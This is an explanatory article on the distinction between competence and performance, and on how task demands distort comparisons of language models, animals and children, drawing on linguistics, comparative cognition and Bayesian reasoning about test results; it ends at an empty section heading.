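# Competence and performance in comparisons of AI systems with humans and animals

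## What competence and performance mean

Cognitive scientists distinguish between the competence and the performance of a system, which can be an adult, a child, an ape or a computer program. Competence is what the system's knowledge or computations would allow it to do on a kind of task under ideal conditions. Performance is how well its behaviour meets the standard of success on a particular test. Researchers observe only performance, but the claims they care about are usually about competence, such as that apes cannot learn grammar or that a chatbot cannot reason by analogy.

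### Chomsky's distinction

The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that language in concrete situations. The usual illustration is a sentence with clauses nested inside clauses, such as this one from Gibson's *Syntax* (2025): "The boy who the dog which the cat chased bit was upset." Most English speakers get lost around "chased bit", even though they know every rule in the sentence. They easily follow "The boy who the dog bit was upset", and the longer sentence only applies the same rule again, to the dog. The meaning doesn't cause the difficulty either, since "The cat chased the dog which bit the boy who was upset" describes much the same events and is easy to read.

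Gibson attributes the difficulty to memory. A reader who has reached "cat" has to remember five unfinished grammatical links: "boy" still needs "was", "who" and "dog" both need "bit", and "which" and "cat" both need "chased". In the easy version, nearly every word connects to a close neighbour. Chomsky similarly explained that a device with limited memory can handle any number of clauses that follow one another in a chain, but clauses nested inside one another soon exceed its capacity.

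Chomsky therefore distinguished whether a sentence is grammatical from whether it is acceptable, meaning natural and easy to follow without pencil and paper. Grammaticality depends on the rules of the language, and so on competence. Acceptability is a matter of performance, and is affected by memory, intonation and style. He also noticed that a relative clause inside another relative clause seems harder to follow than other kinds of nesting, which a simple shortage of memory would not predict. He suggested that the mind may have one procedure for each type of phrase and have trouble starting a procedure that is already running. Explaining a difficulty by performance therefore means proposing a mechanism that could turn out to be wrong.

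Some linguists reject this appeal to memory limits. They call doubly nested sentences ungrammatical because nobody produces them in ordinary use. Gibson replies that the same structure gives readers little trouble with different words, as in "the book which the author who I met at the party wrote". If English had a rule against double nesting, that phrase ought to sound wrong too. Memory limits can also make an ungrammatical sentence seem acceptable. "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" lacks a verb for the nurse, but readers often prefer it to the complete sentence, which has "admitted" before "met".

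Researchers still disagree about how far competence and performance diverge in language. Chomsky's theory describes an ideal speaker who never forgets, tires or makes mistakes, and linguists in that tradition think real speech is a poor guide to the underlying rules. Others think the gap is narrow enough for a learner to work out the rules from ordinary speech. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that language models give some support to the second view, because they learn a good deal of grammar from text alone.

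### Two definitions

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) stays close to Chomsky's definitions when comparing people and machines. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is how the system behaves when someone prompts it to express that knowledge. Firestone contrasts the nested sentence with a Mandarin sentence, which an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand because they lack the knowledge, not because of a limit on memory or attention.

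Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, prefer to define competence without the word "knowledge". They define it as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely the system's behaviour comes to that standard. They proposed this wording with machines in mind. Under this definition, we can say that a pocket calculator has the capacity to add without deciding whether it knows any arithmetic. A critic might object that only people know things, so that attributing competence to a language model treats it as a person, but this objection applies only if competence is defined as knowledge.

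Under the new wording, performance depends on a standard, so two testers with different standards can score the same behaviour differently. Competence depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions", because with enough help almost any system could pass. Millière and Rathkopf reduce this problem by tying competence to generality. On their account, a program that looks up memorised sums in a table is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a sum that is missing from the table.

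On either definition, a system can have the competence but perform badly, or perform well without it. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who knows the material but fails an exam out of anxiety, and a student who knows nothing but passes by cheating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes close parallels in language models. A model may pass a psychological test because the questions and answers were in its training data. Another may fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A single pass or failure therefore does not settle whether a model has the capacity being tested.

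Millière is more cautious about applying the distinction to machines. Many human failures come from temporary conditions, such as distraction, that an experimenter can remove. In a language model, the nearest equivalent may be a competing computation that interferes with the right one. Millière also warns that testers tend to apply a double standard, excusing people's mistakes as performance errors but requiring a near-perfect score from a model before crediting it with the same competence.

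### What can get in the way

A performance factor is anything outside the competence under test that changes the result. When the factor is part of the test itself, such as a requirement to answer in a set format, it is a task demand. Performance factors fall roughly into five groups:

- Input: people see sharply and in colour only near the centre of their gaze, while an image classifier may receive every part of a picture at the same resolution. As Firestone observes, the two can therefore process different images of the same photograph.
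- Memory and computation: a student who fails to solve a problem mentally may solve it at once with pen and paper.
- Response format: many image classifiers must choose a label from a fixed list, so they have no way to report that a pattern looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one.
- Understanding of the task: in a false-belief test, a child has to work out where somebody will look for an object that has moved in his absence. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail only because the wording of the question confuses her.
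- Motivation: in the mirror test, an animal passes if it uses its reflection to find and remove a mark on its own body. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself perfectly well and have no wish to remove the mark.

Whether something counts as a performance factor depends on what the tester wants to measure. Limited memory is a performance factor in a test of grammar, but it is what a test of memory is meant to measure.

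### Capability and propensity

People who evaluate AI systems use a related pair of terms, capability and propensity. Capability is their word for competence, meaning what a model can do if it tries. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between what a subject can do and what it tends to do. Performance is a result on a test and depends on both a model's capabilities and its propensities, so propensity is not another name for performance.

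Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the subject's level of the capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the item, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. The chance of success always increases with $\theta$. It is 50% when the subject's level equals the difficulty and, with $a = 1$, about 88% when the level is two units higher.

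Propensities behave differently, because both too much and too little can do harm. Take a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. On average the options are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A very cautious subject takes the first, a reckless one takes the last, and both miss the best option. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

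$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency. They choose the factor $A$, and make the slope $a$ steeper for narrow bands, so that success is certain in the middle of the band and has a probability of about one half at either edge. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

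Romero and colleagues describe a system that likes red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference does. They also describe a system that could assign staff to tasks optimally but lets gender or age influence its assignments. Both systems have the capability they need but fail because of a tendency, or propensity. In experiments on language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. They report that the propensity to answer without the necessary information mattered on tests where half of the questions can't be answered from the passage.

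Regulators have taken up both terms. Developers who sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice must test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation means the prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training that testers use to try to bring out what a model can do. In practice, it stands in for "ideal conditions". Signatories must also look at propensities, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example. Safety researchers sometimes use "propensity" more narrowly. In *PropensityBench*, a test of language models, it means how likely a model is to pursue harmful actions once it has the power to do so.

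### How much a failure tells

Performance factors weaken the evidence that a failure provides, and it is possible to put numbers on how much. Suppose a tester begins with even odds that a subject has some competence, and that a subject without it always fails. Let $f$ be the chance that a competent subject fails anyway. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5f}{0.5f + 0.5} = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

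If an incompetent subject always fails and performance factors make a competent one fail 80% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that a subject is competent from 50% to only about 44%. If a competent subject would fail 10% of the time, the same failure lowers that probability from 50% to about 9%.

This is why failures on the nested sentence and the Mandarin sentence support different conclusions. People who know English often have trouble with the nested sentence, so $f$ is high and a failure is weak evidence that someone doesn't know English. Mandarin speakers rarely fail to understand a simple Mandarin sentence, so someone who does fail probably doesn't speak the language.

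Repeating the test does not always help much. If a competent subject has an independent 80% chance of failing each time, ten failures in a row lower the probability of competence to about 10%. But if 80% of competent subjects always fail because of the answer format, and the rest always pass, the probability is 44% after one failure and still 44% after ten, so the tester needs a different test.

A success can also be weak evidence of competence if a subject without the competence can succeed by luck. On a question with two possible answers, a guesser is right half the time. If a competent subject is right 90% of the time, a single correct answer raises the probability of competence from 50% to only about 64%.

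The same reasoning applies to an agent's goals. An AI agent that misses a target may be unable to reach it, may not be trying, or may be pursuing something else. Let $f$ now be the chance that an agent that wants the target still misses it. If the task is so hard that $f$ is 80%, a single miss is weak evidence that the agent wants something else. Estimating $f$ requires some idea of what the agent can do, so we have to judge its competence before we can judge its goals.

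In the example of the two pots of money, a system that picks the red pot with 100 dollars over the blue one with 101 may be bad at comparing close numbers, or it may prefer red. A tester can swap the colours to help tell which. A system that confuses close numbers will keep making mistakes at about the same rate, whereas one that prefers red will now choose correctly every time, with no change in its ability to compare numbers.

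## How task demands hide ability in animals and children

Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. To test whether infants know this, psychologists used a task that required only looking, which even young babies can do. The infants watched a puppet show in which objects either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under them. They stared longer at the floating objects, which Firestone takes as evidence that they knew about gravity all along.

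Changing a test in this way can also make subjects seem to understand more than they do. Infants may stare at a floating object just because it looks odd, without expecting it to fall. If a test is made easy enough for a subject with clumsy hands, a subject that understands nothing about gravity may pass it too. Researchers have argued about this trade-off for decades in work on self-control in animals, on what chimpanzees and children understand about other minds, and on whether apes can learn a language.

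### Self-control and the moving hand

The psychologist Jean Piaget designed the A-not-B task to study when infants understand that objects still exist out of sight. An infant finds a toy in place A several times, watches an adult hide it in place B, and often still reaches for A. Many researchers now use the task to measure self-control, because a successful subject has to suppress the habit of reaching for A.

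MacLean, Hare and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), gave a version of the A-not-B task to 344 animals from 27 species of mammals and birds. Each animal faced three containers in a row. A person put food in the container at one end, and the animal had to find it there three consecutive times. On the test trial, the person put the food in the same container and then moved it, in full view, to the container at the other end. Each animal had one test trial and passed if it searched the new container first.

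They gave a second task to 439 animals from 32 species. The animals learned to fetch food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and then had ten trials with a transparent one. Reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall counted as an error. Among the 23 species that took both tasks, scores on the two correlated at 0.53. Absolute brain size predicted a species' scores better than brain size relative to body size did. It accounted for 43% to 60% of the differences between species on the cylinder task and on the combined score.

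The A-not-B scores fitted this account less well. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample but the lowest score. Without the elephant, brain size did predict A-not-B scores across the rest of the sample, but still not significantly among the non-primates. MacLean and colleagues advised extreme caution about the elephant's result.

The A-not-B task requires an animal to follow food as a human hand moves it from one container to another. Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016) suspected that many non-primates had failed largely because they were bad at this, rather than because they lacked self-control. They tested New Caledonian crows on the task before and after training. Some crows learned to follow rewards that a person moved by hand, while others practised an unrelated choice task that also required inhibition. The crows trained to track hands were more likely to pass afterwards.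 If the crows had first failed for lack of self-control, practising inhibition should have helped them at least as much. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) cite this result in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* as a reason for leaving the task out of their own experiment.

MacLean and colleagues had tried to guard against such problems. Every animal had to pass the same familiarisation trials, and the number of trials a species needed did not significantly predict its test score. But the food went into the same container on every familiarisation trial, so once an animal had found it there, it could succeed by going back to the same place without watching the hand. The trials would have excluded an animal that couldn't see the containers or didn't want the food, but they could not have identified one that loses track of food when a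 hand carries it across the table.

The training may have removed an obstacle, or it may have taught the crows the answer. A crow that has learned to go wherever the hand stopped last still has to override its habit of going to A, so the test still seems to measure self-control, though the training may have weakened the habit. The result undermines the use of the original scores to rank species by self-control, but it doesn't show how well an elephant would do after similar training.

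Kabadayi and colleagues raise other objections to the A-not-B data. Each animal had only one trial, which is a crude measure of something that varies by degrees. An animal that searched the middle container was counted as failing at self-control, although that container had never held food and the animal had no habit of looking there. Nine of the 36 species in the study never took the test.

They therefore repeated only the cylinder task, with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The ravens succeeded on every trial, the jackdaws on 97% and the crows on 92%. In the earlier study, chimpanzees succeeded on 100% of trials and gorillas on about 94%. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly 26 times as large as a raven's, so absolute brain size can't be a good general predictor of scores across birds and mammals, although it did predict them among the ten bird species with available data.

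The cylinder task also demands an understanding of transparent walls, which an animal may lack. Kabadayi and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier data trial by trial and found that four bird species, three of them small songbirds, improved over the ten trials. Those birds may have been learning about transparency. MacLean and colleagues had recognized this problem but thought ten trials were enough for an animal to adjust. Kabadayi and colleagues prefer to test only animals already familiar with transparent surfaces, as all of their own birds were.

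I think a sceptic could fairly turn this around.

A raven that learned when young that it cannot peck through plastic may feel little temptation to try, in which case the test doesn't measure its self-control. Errors are also hard to interpret, because some of the birds that touched the cylinder first seemed to be exploring it rather than lunging at the food.

Researchers also disagree about what these tasks measure at their best. Kabadayi and colleagues, following the psychologist Michael Beran, use "self-control" only for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. By that definition, both tasks test only whether an animal can hold back a movement.

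Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests of inhibitory control often lack validity and reliability. The cylinder task and its variants were the most popular. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) finds that differences in emotion and motivation affect scores mainly through attention, and recommends controlling for attention in every test. Some researchers now do so. In *Kea (Nestor notabilis) represent object trajectory and identity*, the experimenters trained ten kea, a species of parrot, to follow human hands before testing anything else.

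Others still treat the old scores as direct measures of ability. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) takes the A-not-B data as evidence that only monkeys and apes can inhibit a habit, since no other group in the sample did better than the one in three expected from guessing. But an animal that had lost track of the food would also have to guess, so a score at chance doesn't show that it can't inhibit a habit.

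### What chimpanzees know about seeing

In *What Young Chimpanzees Know About Seeing* (1996), Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy asked whether chimpanzees understand that other individuals see things. Their seven young chimpanzees already knew how to beg for food by holding out a hand. In the tests, each chimpanzee could beg from one of two people, only one of whom could see it. In one test, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. In another, one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers.

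The chimpanzees preferred a person who faced them to one who had turned her back. In most of the other conditions they begged from both people about equally often. They improved with practice, but further tests suggested they had learned to look for a visible face rather than work out who could see them. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that young chimpanzees probably don't understand seeing as a mental state.

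Critics pointed out that begging relies on a partner who wants to hand over food. Chimpanzees more often compete for food, and might use what they know about seeing only when a rival is present. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) therefore put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food in it. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates normally leave food to a dominant, so they would do well to go for the hidden piece, and they did get it more often.

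Two controls made the result more convincing. In some trials the experimenters let the subordinate out slightly first, so it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's movements. In others they used a transparent barrier, and the preference for the food behind it disappeared, so the subordinates were not simply drawn to food next to a barrier.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) ran a similar competition and did not find that subordinates went to the hidden food first. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) traced the different result to the distance between the two pieces of food. When the pieces are close together, a dominant can take both, so a subordinate gains little by choosing well. When they placed the pieces further apart, subordinates again preferred the hidden one. The failed replication was thus explained by a performance factor, the spacing of the food.

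A deeper objection is that the chimpanzees may have responded to the dominant's behaviour without attributing any mental state to it. A subordinate could follow a rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant has faced it" without any idea of what the dominant saw. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that more experiments of the same type would not settle the question, because any animal that judges what another sees must rely on some visible cue, and it could always respond to that cue alone.

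The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call accept that both accounts fit the data. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, they argue that an understanding of other minds explains all the results together, whereas the alternative needs a separate learned rule for each experiment. The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers add that sceptics produce each new rule only after they know the result. This argument is reasonable against a list of invented rules, but weaker against a few general rules that a social animal could easily learn, such as one about where its rivals have been facing.

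Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans without begging or competition, by showing them films and recording where they looked. In one film, a man watched a person in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. After the man left, the costumed figure moved and then ran away. When the man came back with a stick, an ape that understood his false belief should have expected him to strike the haystack where he had last seen the figure. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked at that one first. In a second experiment, about a hidden object, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the place that fitted the man's belief. The first result could easily be luck, since coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The second is less easily explained by chance.

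The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" would also produce these looks. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) designed a test to separate the two accounts, building on an older proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. They first let some apes handle a new kind of barrier that was opaque, and let others handle one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier tended to look where the man would wrongly expect the object to be.

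Both groups of apes watched the same man do the same things, so a rule about his visible behaviour cannot explain why the groups looked in different places. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see. This supports the claim that apes understand something about seeing, but does not establish that they understand belief as human adults do.

### False belief in young children

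The standard test of children's understanding of belief uses a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds say she will look in the box, where the marble really is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies and found that children in many countries move from mostly wrong to mostly right answers during the preschool years. Some changes to the test made it easier, but the youngest children still did no better than chance. Wellman and colleagues took this as evidence that children's understanding of belief really does change.

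On the other view, three-year-olds know that people can have false beliefs, but the test overwhelms them. They have to follow the story, suppress their own knowledge of where the marble is, interpret the question and produce an answer at nearly the same time. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) tried to reduce these demands for children aged two and a half. In their story, a girl called Emma leaves an apple in one of two containers, and somebody takes it away. The children never learn where it went, so they have no true location to suppress. Before asking where Emma would look, the experimenters also gave the children practice at answering "where" questions by pointing to one of two pictures.

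With two practice questions, the children chose the right container more often than chance. They failed when the experimenters made the practice less useful, or when they had the practice but the story left the apple in the other container. Both changes seem to have been necessary, as one would expect if either demand alone was enough to overload a child of that age. Grosso, Schuwerk and colleagues (2019) later repeated the experiment with 33-month-olds, who also succeeded.

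Yet children may have been able to answer the easier story correctly without thinking about beliefs, because a child who simply points to the last place where she saw the apple will be right. The comparison between the practised and unpractised children doesn't rule this out, because a child has to cope with the question before she can apply any rule, including this one. In the standard story the same shortcut gives the wrong answer, since the child last saw the marble in the box. Having seen it there makes the test much more demanding for her, but it also makes a correct answer better evidence that she is thinking about beliefs.

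A similar doubt applies to older children who pass the standard test. Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010) found that some of them fail when the person in the story has seen everything and so has a true belief. These children may be following a rule that somebody who has been away will get things wrong. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) reply that children suspect a trick because the question is so trivial when the person knows the answer. If so, their failure on the true-belief question comes from a performance factor.

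Other researchers tried to test children without asking them questions. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 two-year-olds as they watched an actor who had a false belief about where a toy was. Seventeen of them looked first to the place where she would expect it to be. Many psychologists cited this as strong evidence that very young children understand false belief.

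Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 160 children of about the same age, in two laboratories and with two of the original researchers taking part. Only about half of the children looked to the correct side, both when they had to consider a false belief and when they just had to predict an ordinary reach. The method had failed to get two-year-olds to predict actions at all, so the null result is little evidence about whether they understand beliefs, but it does remove a well-known piece of evidence that they do.

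Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018) had already tried to repeat four well-known tests based on where people look before an action. Only one worked reliably, and it stopped working once they removed some flaws in its design. These failures are also a reason for some caution about the apes, because Krupenye and colleagues adapted their method from this research on infants. The barrier experiment is less open to this doubt because it compared two groups of apes on the same film.

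### Language in apes

Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak English, possibly because their vocal tract can't produce the sounds. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner avoided this obstacle by teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that she learned to use 132 signs in her first few years, and that she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people thought she had made up a phrase for something she had no sign for. She may instead have signed "water" because she saw water and then "bird" because she saw a bird, and a single anecdote can't show which explanation is right.

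The psychologist Herbert Terrace began a similar project with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, hoping that Nim would learn to make sentences. Nim grew up with people and learned signs and short phrases. At first Terrace thought that some of Nim's combinations of signs followed rules, but he changed his mind when he reviewed videos of Nim with his teachers. The teachers were unconsciously prompting Nim, often with the signs that suited the occasion.

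In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) reported that only about 12% of Nim's signing in the videos was spontaneous. Nim often repeated part of what a teacher had just signed. Children also imitate, but they do so less as they grow older, and their sentences get longer, while Nim's did not. His longest utterance was sixteen signs long, began "give orange me give eat orange me", and mostly repeated the same few words. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a simpler strategy, in which an animal keeps signing until someone gives it the orange.

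They also compare the prompting to the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and stopped at the right number because his questioner unknowingly signalled when to stop. Such a cue is a performance factor that raises a score instead of lowering it, and an observer who expects success may easily miss it.

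Supporters of ape language replied that the way Nim was taught had hurt his performance. He had about 60 teachers in less than four years, and many of his lessons were drills in a small, bare room. O'Sullivan and Yeager (1989) later recorded him in relaxed conversation and found that he signed spontaneously much more often than in a drill, so the drills had made him look worse in one respect. But spontaneous signing does not require grammar, and Yang (2013) found that Nim's sign combinations were less varied than they would have been if he had followed a rule for putting any two signs together, while young children's phrases were as varied as such a rule predicts.

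Firestone regards the chimpanzee Nim as a case where a fairer test confirmed a difference between species. Nim used signs, so his vocal tract couldn't hold him back, but he still didn't learn the rules for building complex sentences. That makes a lack of competence more likely, although signing removed only one obstacle and Nim was only one chimpanzee.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues (1993) removed another task demand by testing comprehension. They gave spoken requests to Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up keyboard symbols while researchers were teaching his mother. He carried out about 72% of 660 requests correctly, compared with about 66% for a two-year-old girl. Kanzi clearly understood many words, but it is less certain that he understood grammar, since a listener who catches only "put", "ball" and "fridge" can guess what to do. Requests that differ only in word order test grammar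 better, because a listener who relies on key words can't tell them apart.

### When a test is too easy

Bayes' rule shows the trade-off once subjects without the competence can pass as well. Let $s$ be a competent subject's chance of passing, and $g$ the chance that a subject without the competence passes by some simpler process. Again with even odds beforehand,

$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s}{s+g}, \qquad P(\text{competent} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-g)}$$

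A demanding test has a low $s$ and a low $g$. Simplifying it usually raises both. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Test | $s$ | $g$ | Probability of competence after a pass | Probability of competence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Too easy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Easy, with the simpler process blocked | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

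Passing a demanding test is strong evidence of competence, but failing it is almost no evidence that competence is missing. When a test is too easy, passing it is weak evidence of competence. A tester who switches from the demanding test to the easy one and sees many more passes has learned little, because subjects without the competence would also pass more often.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a high bar produces more false negatives and a low bar more false positives, and that the right balance depends partly on the consequences of each error. Someone deciding how to house chimpanzees may prefer to overestimate their abilities, because the animals suffer if the estimate is too low. A scientist reconstructing how language evolved has no such reason to prefer one error to the other.

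Researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by blocking the simpler process without making the task harder. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst did this with Clever Hans in 1907 by having people ask questions whose answers they did not know. The sums were no harder and Hans still answered with his hoof, but now he usually got them wrong.

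## Fair comparisons between species and between people and machines

A researcher who compares two kinds of subject can give both the same test or adapt the test to each. Identical conditions can be unfair because they may suit one subject better than the other. Psychologists once doubted that dogs can keep track of hidden objects, because dogs did badly on a task also used with infants. The experimenter put a reward in a small container, moved it behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Dogs have since done well on several other tests of the same ability.

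A comparison is species-fair if success or failure doesn't depend on constraints that differ between the subjects and are beside the point. A simple model shows why this is hard to achieve. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the scores that two subjects would get under ideal conditions, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the points that each loses to performance factors. Then

$$\text{observed difference} = (c_A - c_B) - (d_A - d_B)$$

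The difference between two subjects' scores equals the difference in their competence only if both lose the same number of points to factors other than competence. Identical conditions don't guarantee this, since a dog may lose more points than a child when a container moves. Adapting the test can bring the losses closer together, but a change that helps only one subject may also let that subject pass without the competence.

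### Apes and children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what somebody was looking at or trying to do.

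Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether people are generally more intelligent than apes, or whether young children have special social skills that help them learn everything else from the people around them. The table gives the average scores on the two sets of tests and on four individual tasks.

| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
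| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding a person's cues to a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Showing a person where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tests, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong evidence that humans have special social skills.

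In the same year the primatologist Christophe Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, objected to the way most experiments compare apes with children. The children live with their families, while the apes live in captivity. The children deal with a member of their own species and human objects, in the same room as the experimenter and often with a parent beside them. The apes deal with a human and human objects too, but through a barrier and without their mothers.

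Boesch counted the results of 23 studies. Of the 16 that put a barrier in front of the chimpanzees but not the children, 13 concluded that humans were superior, compared with 1 of the 7 others. Of the 12 that let only the children have a parent present, 11 reached that conclusion, compared with 3 of the 11 others. These differences don't show that barriers or absent mothers caused the apes to fail, because studies that used barriers may also have tested different abilities, or apes with different upbringings.

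Some of these objections apply to the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues. A human tested every subject, and each child had a parent in the room, although the parent had instructions not to help. The barrier is less of a problem, because the children also sat behind a plastic window.

The physical tests provide a useful control. The same person tested each ape on both sets of tests, so an ape that was nervous, bored or missing its mother should have lost points on both. If chimpanzees lose equally many points on each set, the loss disappears when we subtract the physical gap from the social gap:

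$$(74 - 36) - (68 - 68) = 38$$

This calculation is rough because guessing could succeed on 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. Guessing raises low scores, which narrows any gap on the physical tests. The subtraction also doesn't remove a handicap that affects only the social tests. An ape with little experience of human gestures could do well with sticks and cups but badly when it had to learn from a person, even if it understood other apes well.

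Herrmann and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed out that apes in earlier studies with the same social tasks had not done significantly better with a partner of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes around new people and objects, and bolder apes did no better than others on the social tests. Boesch found no significant effect of human testers in his count of studies either, but nearly all the studies used them, so he could hardly have detected one.

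Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tests but better on social ones, perhaps because dogs were bred to live with people. A critic could argue from this that the social tests measure only skill in dealing with humans, rather than social understanding in general.

Boesch's other main argument was that upbringing affects cognition within a species. Most middle-class Western children pass the false-belief test by the age of four. Among the Mofu of Cameroon, most children didn't pass until nine, and most Tainae children in Papua New Guinea still failed at fourteen. Chimpanzees that grew up alone failed the mirror test, while those with richer social lives passed. If experience matters this much, neither a few captive apes nor middle-class Western children can represent their whole species.

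Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that there was no good evidence that middle-class children differ from others in basic cognitive skills at very early ages. They accepted that comparing species is difficult but thought careful experiments could do it validly. Boesch's examples mostly come from children of four or older, whereas Herrmann and colleagues tested two-year-olds, so both sides could be right about the children they had in mind. The false-belief scores need the same caution as the ape scores, because a child who isn't used to answering an adult's questions about a story may fail for that reason alone.

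In *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition* (2020), Boesch argued that Daniel Povinelli's seven captive chimpanzees had lived such unusual lives that they could not support any conclusion about the species. Haun (2016) had rejected the assumption that sanctuary chimpanzees are unrepresentative by default, and called for direct comparisons between populations. Comparing populations directly seems the better approach, because it allows for the possibility that upbringing affects some abilities much more than others.

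Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019), in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition*, argued that many studies had confused the effects of species with those of experience. These studies compared Western people with captive apes that had little experience of Western ways of interacting, and often tested the two groups by different procedures. The groups can also differ in age. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times as old as the children.

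Leavens and his students showed how age can mislead researchers in a test where the experimenter looked above the container that held a reward. Six-year-old chimpanzees found the reward easily, and Povinelli's group took this as a sign that they followed the direction of the head without understanding what the person saw. According to the University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths*, university students used the same cue just as easily. Adults understand what other people see, so success with this cue isn't evidence that a subject lacks that understanding.

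Tomasello (2018) agreed that the settings for apes and children had not been identical. He also noted that most of the early failures came from tasks such as begging, which, unlike the food competitions, required an ape to cooperate with an experimenter. The social tests of 2007 also relied largely on cooperation with a person, so they probably underestimate what apes understand about one another. They are better evidence that two-year-old children learn from people much more quickly than apes do, though they can't show how much of that advantage comes from growing up among people.

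### Using identical and adapted tests together

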